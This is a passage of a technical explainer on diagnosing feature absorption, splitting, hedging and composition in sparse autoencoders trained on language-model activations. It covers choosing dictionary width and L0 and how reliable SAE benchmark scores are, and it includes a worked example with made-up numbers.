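up to a maximum of 1, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. For a child that occurs with its parent 95% of the time, this is $9.5\lambda$. Absorption is slight at $\lambda = 0.02$ and complete from about $\lambda = 0.105$.

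None of this shows how often training ends in an absorbing dictionary, which is a question for trained SAEs.

### Why common tests confuse the failures

Two latents split from the same parent, with decoder directions $u + v_1$ and $u + v_2$, have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the same as "red triangle" and "red circle". An absorbing latent and its parent's latent have a similarity of 0.71, the same as "red triangle" and "red". Hedging raises similarity very little, to only 0.05 for two otherwise unrelated latents that each contain 0.24 of the same missing feature.

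A meta-SAE can break a latent $u + v$ into $u$ and $v$ whether the latent comes from splitting, absorption or composition. Looking for the parts in the original dictionary helps tell these causes apart. If the parent has no latent there, the concept has split. If the parent has a latent that doesn't fire when the child's latent does, the cause is probably absorption.

The k-sparse probe can count absorption as splitting. If a child makes up more than about 6% of a concept's examples, adding its latent to the probe can raise the F1 score by more than the threshold of 0.03, even if the general latent still covers everything else. The absorption score in the same paper, by Chanin and colleagues, then misses the case too, because it leaves out any token that activates a latent the probe counted as part of a split. The excluded tokens include those where the child's latent fires in place of the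 parent's.

Widening a dictionary can make hedging look like splitting. Suppose a narrow dictionary has the hedged latent $u + 0.24v$, and a wider one has separate latents for parent and child. The new parent latent has a similarity of 0.97 to the old latent. If the new child latent is clean, its similarity to the old latent is 0.23, and stitching with a threshold of 0.7 correctly marks it as novel. If the child latent absorbs the parent, its direction is $u + v$ and the similarity is 0.85. Stitching then links the old latent to both new ones and wrongly reports a split, when the parent kept its latent and the child had none before.

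### Not every miss is absorption

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined errors in the latents of trained SAEs. They used 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and 168,964 tokens labelled by first letter. For each letter, they chose the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens.

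Only 19% of the tokens that these latents missed were cases of absorption. Many of the others were words whose first letter the model itself represents weakly. Among Indonesian verbs starting with "ber", for instance, the linear probe still recognised 84 that the letter's main latents missed, and only one of these was absorbed. Across SAEs, the overall miss rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. Counting only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired raised the correlation to 0.95. A miss is therefore hard to interpret without checking which other latents fired on that token.

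False alarms can also mislead. The latent for "b" also fired on tokens like "getBean" and "listBox". Every letter's latent fired on 25–90% of the tokens that had the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3–27% of those that had it in neither place. The latents seem to represent something like "this letter is near the start". Someone who assumed the feature was "starts with b" could mistake this different boundary for hedging.

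Zhang, Lin and colleagues also question whether absorption needs a hierarchy. In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That second latent fired on "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "isStatic", and only 56% of the tokens it fired on started with "s". They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

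Part of their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They report that 99.99% of 7,067 absorbing latents were not nested with the parent's latent, meaning that neither fired on most of the other's tokens. But absorption stops the parent's latent from firing on tokens where the absorbing latent fires, so the two would often fail to nest even if the underlying features did. A better argument is that about half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fired did not belong to the letter. A test for hierarchy should therefore compare labelled features rather than the firing of latents.

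They also found that the encoder's weights may not show why a parent's latent doesn't fire. In TopK SAEs with *K* = 20, the parent's latent had a positive value before the TopK step on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child's latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The TopK step set the parent's latent to zero because 20 other latents had higher values. In such an SAE, the encoder needn't contain the negative child component $-\delta v$.

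### A procedure in five steps

The steps below go from cheap to expensive. The first four need only the trained SAE, the model's activations and labels.

1. **Find the candidate latents.** Train a linear probe for the concept, then a k-sparse probe to find the latents that carry it. Another option is to rank latents by the cosine similarity between their encoder direction and the linear probe. Chanin and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results for first letters. If no latent does well alone but several do well together, suspect splitting or composition.

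2. **Examine misses and false alarms.** List the inputs where the linear probe is right but the main latent is silent or unusually weak, and note which other latents fire. A group of misses with a common description and its own latent suggests absorption. Misses on which no related latent fires suggest weak encoding or a poorly set threshold. If the false alarms share a second property, it may be a hedged feature, or the latent may represent a slightly different concept.

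3. **Compare encoder and decoder with the probe directions.** Measure how much of each suspected feature the two directions contain. For a parent and child, train one probe to separate the parent alone from neither, and another to separate both from the parent alone. This keeps the child out of the parent's probe. A component of similar size in encoder and decoder suggests hedging. A negative component in the encoder alone suggests absorption. For a TopK SAE, also check whether the silent latent had a positive value before the TopK step.

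4. **Check how the features occur together.** Count how often $v$ is present with and without $u$, and how often $u$ is present when $v$ is. If $u$ is always present when $v$ is, they are nested, which allows absorption, splitting or hedging. If $v$ is equally common with and without $u$, they are independent, which leaves composition. If they are correlated but not nested, hedging is the most likely cause when one of them has no latent.

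5. **Widen the dictionary.** Add latents, and train the old and the extended version on the same further data. A hedged component should leave the old latent's decoder once the missing feature has its own latent. Gaps due to absorption should remain or grow.

In the third step, setting the child's latent to zero, as in the "short" example, can confirm suspected absorption. Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed only if the latent with the largest effect on their first-letter score exceeded the next largest effect by at least 1.0 and had a cosine similarity to the probe above 0.025. They describe the result as a conservative estimate because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents.

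This test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer. For later layers, the suggested alternative is to measure what share of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from the suspected latent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used this version with a minimum share of 40%. This measure is faster, but it does not show that the model uses the information.

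### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. A user has 10,000 labelled tokens, 1,000 of them animal words, and wants to know whether latent A represents "animal". A linear probe for animals has an F1 of 0.98.

The first candidate, latent A, fires on 790 of the animal words and on 30 other tokens, for an F1 of 0.87. The second, latent D, fires only on the 200 words for dogs. Together they reach an F1 of 0.98. The rise of 0.11 is far above the threshold of 0.03, so this counts as a split under the k-sparse test.

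Latent A misses 210 animal words, including all 200 dog words, and latent D fires on every dog word. The other ten missed words are names of rare species, for which the linear probe also has low confidence. Of latent A's 30 false alarms, 27 are words such as "barn" and "tractor" in texts about farming. The user trains a probe for farm texts and finds no latent that detects them well.

**Directions.** Using probes for all three properties, the user measures the components of both latents, scaled so that the largest positive component in each row is 1:

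| Direction | Animal | Dog | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, encoder | 1.00 | −0.95 | 0.22 |
| A, decoder | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| D, encoder | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| D, decoder | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Latent A fires when an input scores above 0.3 on its encoder row. An ordinary animal word scores 1.00. A dog word scores 0.05, or 0.27 in a farm text, so the latent doesn't fire. A farm text without an animal word scores 0.22, close enough to the threshold that a little interference can make the latent fire by mistake.

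The dog component is strongly negative in A's encoder and almost absent from its decoder, while D's decoder contains nearly the full animal direction, which is the pattern of absorption. The farm component is about equal in the encoder and decoder, as hedging predicts. When the user sets latent D to zero on dog words, the model no longer treats them as animals.

**Co-occurrence.** All 200 dog words are animal words, so the dog feature is nested in the animal feature. Farm texts contain 300 of the 1,000 animal words (0.30) and 450 of the 9,000 other tokens (0.05), so the farm and animal features are correlated but not nested. The difference between these rates predicts a hedging component of 0.25, which matches A's decoder.

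**Widening.** The user adds latents to one copy of the dictionary, then trains both that copy and the original further. In the widened copy, one new latent detects farm texts. The farm component of A's decoder falls to 0.02 there, compared with 0.24 in the copy without new latents, and A's false alarms fall from 30 to 5. Another new latent detects horses, and A stops firing on 60 horse words, which lowers its recall from 0.79 to 0.73.

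Latent A therefore shows absorption of the dog words and hedging of the farm feature. The report of a split was wrong, because a general animal latent still exists. Composition doesn't fit either, since dogs are always animals. Widening the dictionary removed the hedging but also caused new absorption.

Such a diagnosis applies only to the dictionary tested, and a different L0 can change it. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured how often a letter's main latents fired when a more specific latent did. The rate rose from 41% at an L0 of 40 to 91% at an L0 of 160 and 99% at an L0 of 640. But at an L0 of 640, a letter's main latent fired on at least half the tokens for each of almost nine letters, on average.

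### Conflicting uses of the names

Published scores need the same care, because papers use these names for different things. *HiPACE*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, treats hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder and cites the hedging paper for this view. But in that paper, Chanin and colleagues list equal effects on the encoder and decoder as one of the differences between hedging and absorption. *HiPACE* scores hedging as 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. This score is 0 for the hedged latent $u + rv$ at every value of $r$, but 0.29 for a parent's latent under full absorption. It is 0.28 for latent A in the worked example, entirely because of the dog words.

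*HiPACE* also uses "absorption" differently. Its authors consider a parent direction $u$ and children $u + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are at right angles to $u$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ sets how much is specific to each child. When $k$ children are present at once, a dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs the input perfectly with $k$ active latents. A dictionary with only a parent latent uses one, but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the parent latent is cheaper once

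$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but others call the dictionary with one latent per child full splitting, and the dictionary with only a parent latent hasn't split. The result therefore describes when a sparsity penalty prevents splitting. It applies only if at least two children can be present together. Commas and periods never occur on the same token, so $k$ is 1 and the specific latents are always favored.

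An appendix to *HiPACE* distinguishes this outcome from the gaps in firing that Chanin and colleagues measured. Readers who compare only the headline results could still confuse the two, because both papers link stronger sparsity pressure to more "absorption". In *HiPACE* the term means that a general latent replaces the specific ones, while in Chanin and colleagues' paper it means that specific latents take over from the general one.

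Other papers use names or scores that cover more than one failure. *C²R* gives splitting and full absorption the same score, so a lower score doesn't show which of them a training method has reduced. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* attributes composed latents to factors that often occur together. This is easy to confuse with the correlation that causes hedging, but features can often occur together without being correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present on half of all inputs occur together on a quarter of them.

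## Choosing the width, the sparsity level and the scores to judge them by

No width avoids all four failures. A dictionary with too few latents hedges, and one with many latents can develop splitting, composition and absorption. Chanin and colleagues found hedging degrees above zero even in the widest dictionaries they measured.

Reconstruction error isn't enough to choose a width and sparsity level, because it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, yet give no insight into the model.

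### What changes as a dictionary grows

SAEBench is a set of eight tests. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, which they trained on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. On Gemma 2 2B, most types of SAE followed the same trends:

| Score | What it measures | As width grows |
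|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activations | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a short description of it | Improves |
| Absorption | How much of a first letter's representation lies outside the letter's main latents | Worsens |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted concept | Worsens |
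| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting a few latents damages one concept and spares others | Worsens in Gemma Scope |

Single latents therefore became easier to describe, while whole concepts became harder to isolate. Karvonen and colleagues suspect splitting is the cause, since a concept spread over more latents is harder to delete. They also checked whether SCR fell only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary, but it still fell with width for most SAE types when they varied the number of deleted latents between 5 and 500. In standard ReLU SAEs, SCR instead rose with width, from a very low level.

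SAEs of all widths were trained on the same number of tokens (500 million), so the widest may have been less fully trained. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained separately, show the same trends, so undertraining is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no width yields a canonical set of units, and advised researchers to pick a width that suits their task. A study of how a model handles individual chemical elements needs a dictionary wide enough to have latents for them. A narrower dictionary may work better for a study of punctuation in general, because its general punctuation latent is less likely to have split into more specific ones.

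### Too low an L0 mixes features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a small experiment to show how an L0 that is too low causes latents to mix features, even when every feature has a latent. They generated data from five features at right angles in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so each input had two features on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

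A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. When the researchers started training from the correct dictionary but with an L0 of 1.8, the SAE moved away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature, but none of one another. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the four latents mixed in a negative amount of the first feature. The mixing disappeared when they removed the correlations.

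The cause resembles hedging in a narrow dictionary. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for about one in ten active features can't fire. If the first feature's latent can't fire on some inputs where the feature is present, the latents that do fire can reduce the average error by adding a little of that feature to the reconstruction. Unlike in a narrow dictionary, the feature does have a latent, but that latent can't always fire.

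Suppose a Christmas latent's encoder and decoder directions both have a positive component along the December feature. If the dictionary has no December latent, it is probably too narrow. If it already has a good one, the L0 may be too low, and widening the dictionary is the wrong remedy.

A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features present. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, and those for the most common features were the most wrong. At this L0, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88.

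Researchers commonly compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lowest curve. In this experiment, they would reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, under TopK, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error when some inputs contain more than *K* features. In their example, one feature is present alone on 40% of inputs, both features are present on another 40%, and TopK allows only one latent to fire. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.40. If the first latent mixes the two features in a ratio of three to two, the error falls to 0.15.

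In this example, the error falls to zero if one latent represents the first feature alone and the other represents the sum of both features. This is full absorption, since the second feature never occurs without the first. An L0 that is too low can therefore favour absorption as well as hedging, which fits the higher absorption that Karvonen and colleagues measured at low L0.

The proof leaves out the SAE's biases and predicts a positive mixture for any two features that occur together, so it doesn't explain the negative mixtures in the experiments or why uncorrelated features stayed separate. The decoder bias probably explains both, as it did for narrow dictionaries.

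### Too high an L0, and changing it during training

With an L0 of 18, the SAE in the 50-feature experiment also learned mixtures, but for a different reason, and many of its latents remained correct. When more latents may fire than there are features present, many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the loss no longer singles out the true features. In the extreme case, any set of directions that spans the space can reconstruct the activations.

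An SAE also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to 11, and then trained them a little longer. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 kept many wrong latents. If the right L0 is uncertain, starting high and gradually lowering it is safer.

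JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to the sparsity setting in these experiments. Their L0 settled near the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, without anyone setting it directly. This may be because each latent learns its own threshold, while BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents.

### Width and L0 have to change together

The right L0 depends on the width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, they expected it to learn the 25 most common features, an average of 7.6 of which are present at a time. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, but they still contained parts of the 25 missing features, because adjusting L0 doesn't remove the hedging caused by having too few latents.

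Suppose someone finds this hedging and doubles the dictionary to 50 latents but leaves the L0 at 7.6. Every feature can now have a latent, but the L0 is about 30% below the 11 that the wider dictionary needs, so the latents may still mix features. Comparing widths at a single fixed L0 can likewise confuse the effects of a narrow dictionary with those of a low L0.

### Finding a suitable L0

Nobody knows how many features are present in a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should be more alike. They measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

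$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. One trains SAEs at several L0 values and finds the one with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-feature experiment, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In the version with 25 latents, it was lowest at an L0 of 7.6.

The composition score described earlier uses only each latent's most similar neighbour, whereas $c_{\text{dec}}$ averages over every pair, so the two scores are sensitive to different failures. Suppose that, because of splitting or composition, each latent in a dictionary of 32,768 has 20 close relatives with a similarity of 0.5. These add only about 0.0003 to the average. If instead one common feature contributes a component of 0.2 to every latent, the similarity of each pair rises by 0.04. For comparison,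 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B average about 0.017. A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore evidence against widespread mixing, but it provides almost no evidence about splitting, composition or absorption.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the method on BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents. The curve had a clear minimum for layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it rose steeply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that. In both models, the point just before the steep rise was at an L0 of about 200, where k-sparse probes also performed best. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

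The agreement with the probes is useful evidence because the probes use labels and $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't. But the curves are flat, so the method gives much stronger grounds for ruling out an L0 of 20 than for choosing between 200 and 300. The researchers recommend it as one signal among several, mainly for fields such as biology where labelled tests are scarce. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked in small experiments but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

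One L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, most of the Gemma SAE's latents projected more weakly onto unrelated inputs than at 200, which suggests cleaner directions, but a separate group of strong projections had appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others.

### Are published dictionaries too sparse?

Most of the open SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100. They estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

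This warning is reasonable for dictionaries of similar width on that layer, but the measurements cover only a few layers of two small models, so they don't support it as a general claim. A narrower dictionary should need a lower L0, and the right value for a much larger model is unknown.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend a lower L0 range, 50 to 150, for the same layer, as a compromise between conflicting scores. Human interpretability was often better at a low L0, while reconstruction and absorption improved at a high one, and two tests of how well an SAE separates concepts gave better results above 400. Someone who mainly wants to read what latents fire on might accept the lower range. Mixed latents do more harm in detection or steering, because steering with one can push the model towards combinations of features that never occur. For those uses, it makes sense to try an L0 of 200 or more.

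### How the benchmark scores work

*SAEBench*'s version of the k-sparse probe covers 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a passage is in French. For each question, it picks the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a classifier on them and reports its accuracy. A newer version called sae-probes uses 113 datasets.

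Splitting and composition both lower the accuracy with one latent, but absorption may barely lower it. The original version of the test averages each latent's activity over all tokens in a text, so the average changes little if the latent doesn't fire on a few of them.

SCR is the test mentioned under composition, in which a classifier trained on biased data can use gender to predict the profession. The tester deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to a probe for gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

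$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the balanced set, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ belongs to a classifier trained on balanced data. If the accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.5.

TPP needs no biased data. The tester trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and attorney, then deletes the $N$ latents most important to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others' accuracy. If deleting the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.12 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.04 on average, TPP is 0.08.

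A low SCR or TPP score can mean that the concept is spread across more than $N$ latents, as in splitting, or that its latents also carry other concepts. At best, these scores can rank dictionaries. The tests from the earlier sections are still needed to identify which failure a dictionary has.

### How noisy the scores are

Researchers often choose a type of SAE based on small differences in these scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the scores are reliable enough for this. He first ran six of the tests five times each on the same Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, so any difference between runs was noise in the test.

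| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The last column is 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five runs. For TPP with 20 deleted latents, a setting Karvonen and colleagues use for their main results, the same multiple is about 0.06, which is more than the average score of 0.045.

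Repeating the test doesn't remove the differences that arise in training. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each from three random starting points, and saved ten snapshots of every run. Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions more clearly than chance would. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL disentanglement and sae-probes with one and with five latents. On several other scores, including SCR with ten deleted latents and original sparse probing with one latent, a different version did best from each starting point, so anyone who had trained each version once would have picked a winner largely by luck.

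### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin also trained four very different SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. With 500 deleted latents, SCR and TPP fell as training went on, so the SAEs scored highest when they had learned least. TPP fell for every SAE with 50 or more deleted latents. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens even with ten deleted latents.

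A fall in the score can reflect a real change in the SAE. If concepts split further as latents become more specific, deleting a fixed number of latents covers less of each concept. But a score with this property can't measure overall quality, and the ranking of SAEs also changed with the number of latents deleted.

Chanin checked the scores on synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. He trained 35 SAEs of five types and compared their scores on synthetic versions of the tests with how well their decoder directions matched the true features. For single features, sparse probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the match. TPP with ten deleted latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten deleted latents but −0.64 with 500, where better dictionaries tended to score worse.

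He then built an "oracle" whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features in both direction and activation. The oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents deleted.

The oracle represents its own features perfectly but lacks many of the 16,384 in the data, which may help explain its low rank. The biased classifier can partly recognise the unwanted feature from rarer features that depend on it. The oracle has no latents for many of these rarer features, so deleting its latents leaves them in place. A hedged latent contains parts of them, and deleting it removes those parts too, so SCR may reward hedging. The number of deletions could also matter, because when one latent fully represents the unwanted feature, the other nine deletions can only remove something else.

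Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP as measures of SAE quality. The evidence for this is strong for both scores when many latents are deleted, and for TPP when few are. It is more mixed for SCR with ten latents deleted, where the score's correlation with the true match ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data. The worsening of SCR and TPP scores with width is therefore weaker evidence of splitting than it first appeared. The audit didn't cover the absorption score, so it doesn't undermine the finding that absorption worsens with width.

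### Controls with random directions

A stable score can still reward the wrong thing. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by keeping part of an SAE random throughout training. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 73,728 latents, and three kinds of control:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns its thresholds and decoder.
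- With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as ordinary ones. At an L0 of 160, a soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. For automated interpretability, the corresponding soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 and the ordinary one scored 0.90. On RAVEL, the soft-frozen version matched or beat the ordinary one.

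This control is less random than it sounds, because the soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any feature orthogonal to that starting point. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a component of only about 0.02 along a given feature.

The fully frozen controls are more informative. They came close to ordinary SAEs on sparse probing but did clearly worse on explained variance and RAVEL. At an L0 of 225, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder reached an accuracy of 0.70 on sparse probing with one latent, the same as an ordinary SAE, and one with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. The frozen SAEs explained only about 60% of the variance, and those with a frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for an ordinary SAE.

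An experiment in Chanin's audit helps explain this division. He shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because they depend only on when latents fire. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The tests that many people rely on most therefore cannot detect hedged or absorbed components in a decoder.

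He also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, adjusted to fire as often as the trained one. It scored 0.74 on sparse probing with five latents, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE. Among tens of thousands of latents, one can easily correlate with a concept by chance, so a probing score means little without such a baseline.

### Dictionaries with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench*, whose true features are known, to avoid these problems. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which two children of the same parent never occur together. Some features are far more common than others, and an average input contains 34 of them.

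Two scores then compare an SAE with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient evaluates the decoder by pairing latents with features one to one, so as to maximize their total similarity, and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The F1 score evaluates when latents fire by treating each one as a detector for the feature it matches best. Both are useful because the cosine similarity can stay high at an L0 where latents already fire too often.

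Again, good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. SAEs that use matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, reconstructed well without learning the true features. The researchers found that these SAEs exploited the overlap between feature directions.

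One SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on this data with a single high-end GPU, so it is practical to train five at each setting. The data contain only features that are single directions, which is what SAEs are designed for. A method that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model, but success here doesn't show that it will. Results on the benchmark also don't establish how many features a real layer has, and hence which width to choose.

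An SAE may miss most features even when its width and L0 are correct. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs missed nearly all the features, although their width and their L0 of 20 matched the true values, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. This problem is harder than the 50-feature experiment, where the correct L0 was sufficient, because so many directions in so few dimensions overlap heavily.

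### Planning a comparison

It is worth sweeping the width and the L0 together. *SAEBench* uses widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and targets L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. These are reasonable defaults for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest sweeping L0 from 20 to 200, but *Sparse but Wrong* finds the best value at or above the top of that range, so it is better to extend the sweep beyond 200. At each width, $c_{\text{dec}}$ can rule out L0 values that are clearly too low.

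Everything else should stay the same: the model and layer, the training text and its order, the learning rate, and the settings of each test. The number of training tokens is harder to set, because a wide dictionary may need more. One can save snapshots during training to check whether the widest SAE's scores are still changing at the end. If they are, that SAE needs more training before the comparison is fair.

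For the number of repetitions, Chanin gives a formula. If one trains $S$ SAEs with each of two settings, and their scores have a standard deviation $s$ within a setting, the averages differ reliably when the gap exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The threshold is 4.3$s$ for two SAEs per setting, 2.3$s$ for three and 1.5$s$ for five. (The paper prints about 1.6$s$ for three and 1.0$s$ for five, which are lower than its own formula gives.) Three is therefore a sensible minimum, and five is better when the differences are small. The SAEs must come from different random starting points, because repeating a test on one SAE measures only the noise of the test.

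Testing every combination of three widths, six L0 values and three starting points would require 54 SAEs. Training one SAE for each of the 18 pairs of width and L0, then training the two most promising pairs again from three new starting points, would require only 24. The final comparison should use only the new SAEs, because the first ones for those two pairs scored well partly by luck.

The best-supported general score is sae-probes, used alongside reconstruction error as a basic check. Because sae-probes doesn't evaluate the decoder, it needs to be paired with a score that does, such as RAVEL. Scoring an SAE with a frozen decoder and another with random weights shows how much of each score can be reached without full training.

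The choice between the remaining candidates should depend on the concepts that matter for the task. If these concepts are labelled, one can run the k-sparse probe at every width and choose the narrowest dictionary in which a few latents perform nearly as well as the linear probe. The checks for misses, false alarms and mixed directions then show what is wrong with those latents.

Someone who can't train SAEs can still compare published ones. $c_{\text{dec}}$ depends only on the decoder weights, so calculating it for every L0 that a collection offers at a given width takes little compute. If all the available L0s are below 100, the latents may be mixtures of concepts, and a latent direction that points partly towards a second concept is then weak evidence that the model itself connects the two.

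## Nested training: what it improves and what it makes worse

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The first few thousand latents have to work as a narrow dictionary on their own, and the later latents add detail.

### The nested loss

Let $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ be the nested sizes, where $m_n$ is the full width, and let $\hat{a}_m$ be the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and the decoder bias. Training minimises the sum of the losses at all sizes:

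$$\sum_{m} \left( \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right) + \alpha R$$

Here $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. BatchTopK versions leave this penalty out. The encoder runs once, and each level uses the first $m$ of the resulting activations. The first latent therefore contributes to every reconstruction, while the last contributes only to the one that uses all the latents.

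Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed sizes and sizes drawn at random for each batch. Random sizes did about as well or slightly worse, so they used fixed ones in their main experiment.

### Why general latents survive

Take a comma, whose activation contains the general punctuation direction and a direction specific to commas, both of length 1. Suppose the inner level has a punctuation latent, and the comma latent exists only in the outer level. If decoder directions can grow as long as they need to, the loss on that comma is:

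| What fires on the comma | Ordinary SAE | Inner level | Outer level | Nested total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents | $2\lambda$ | $1 + \lambda$ | $2\lambda$ | $1 + 3\lambda$ |
| Only the comma latent, which writes back both directions | $\lambda$ | $2$ | $\lambda$ | $2 + \lambda$ |

In the ordinary SAE, absorption always lowers the loss. In the nested SAE, turning off the punctuation latent on commas leaves the inner level unable to represent the comma, so complete absorption lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Partial absorption still lowers the loss slightly. If the comma latent absorbs a share $\delta$ of the general direction, the loss is lowest when $\delta = \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.02$, the punctuation latent therefore loses 2% of its strength on commas instead of all of it.

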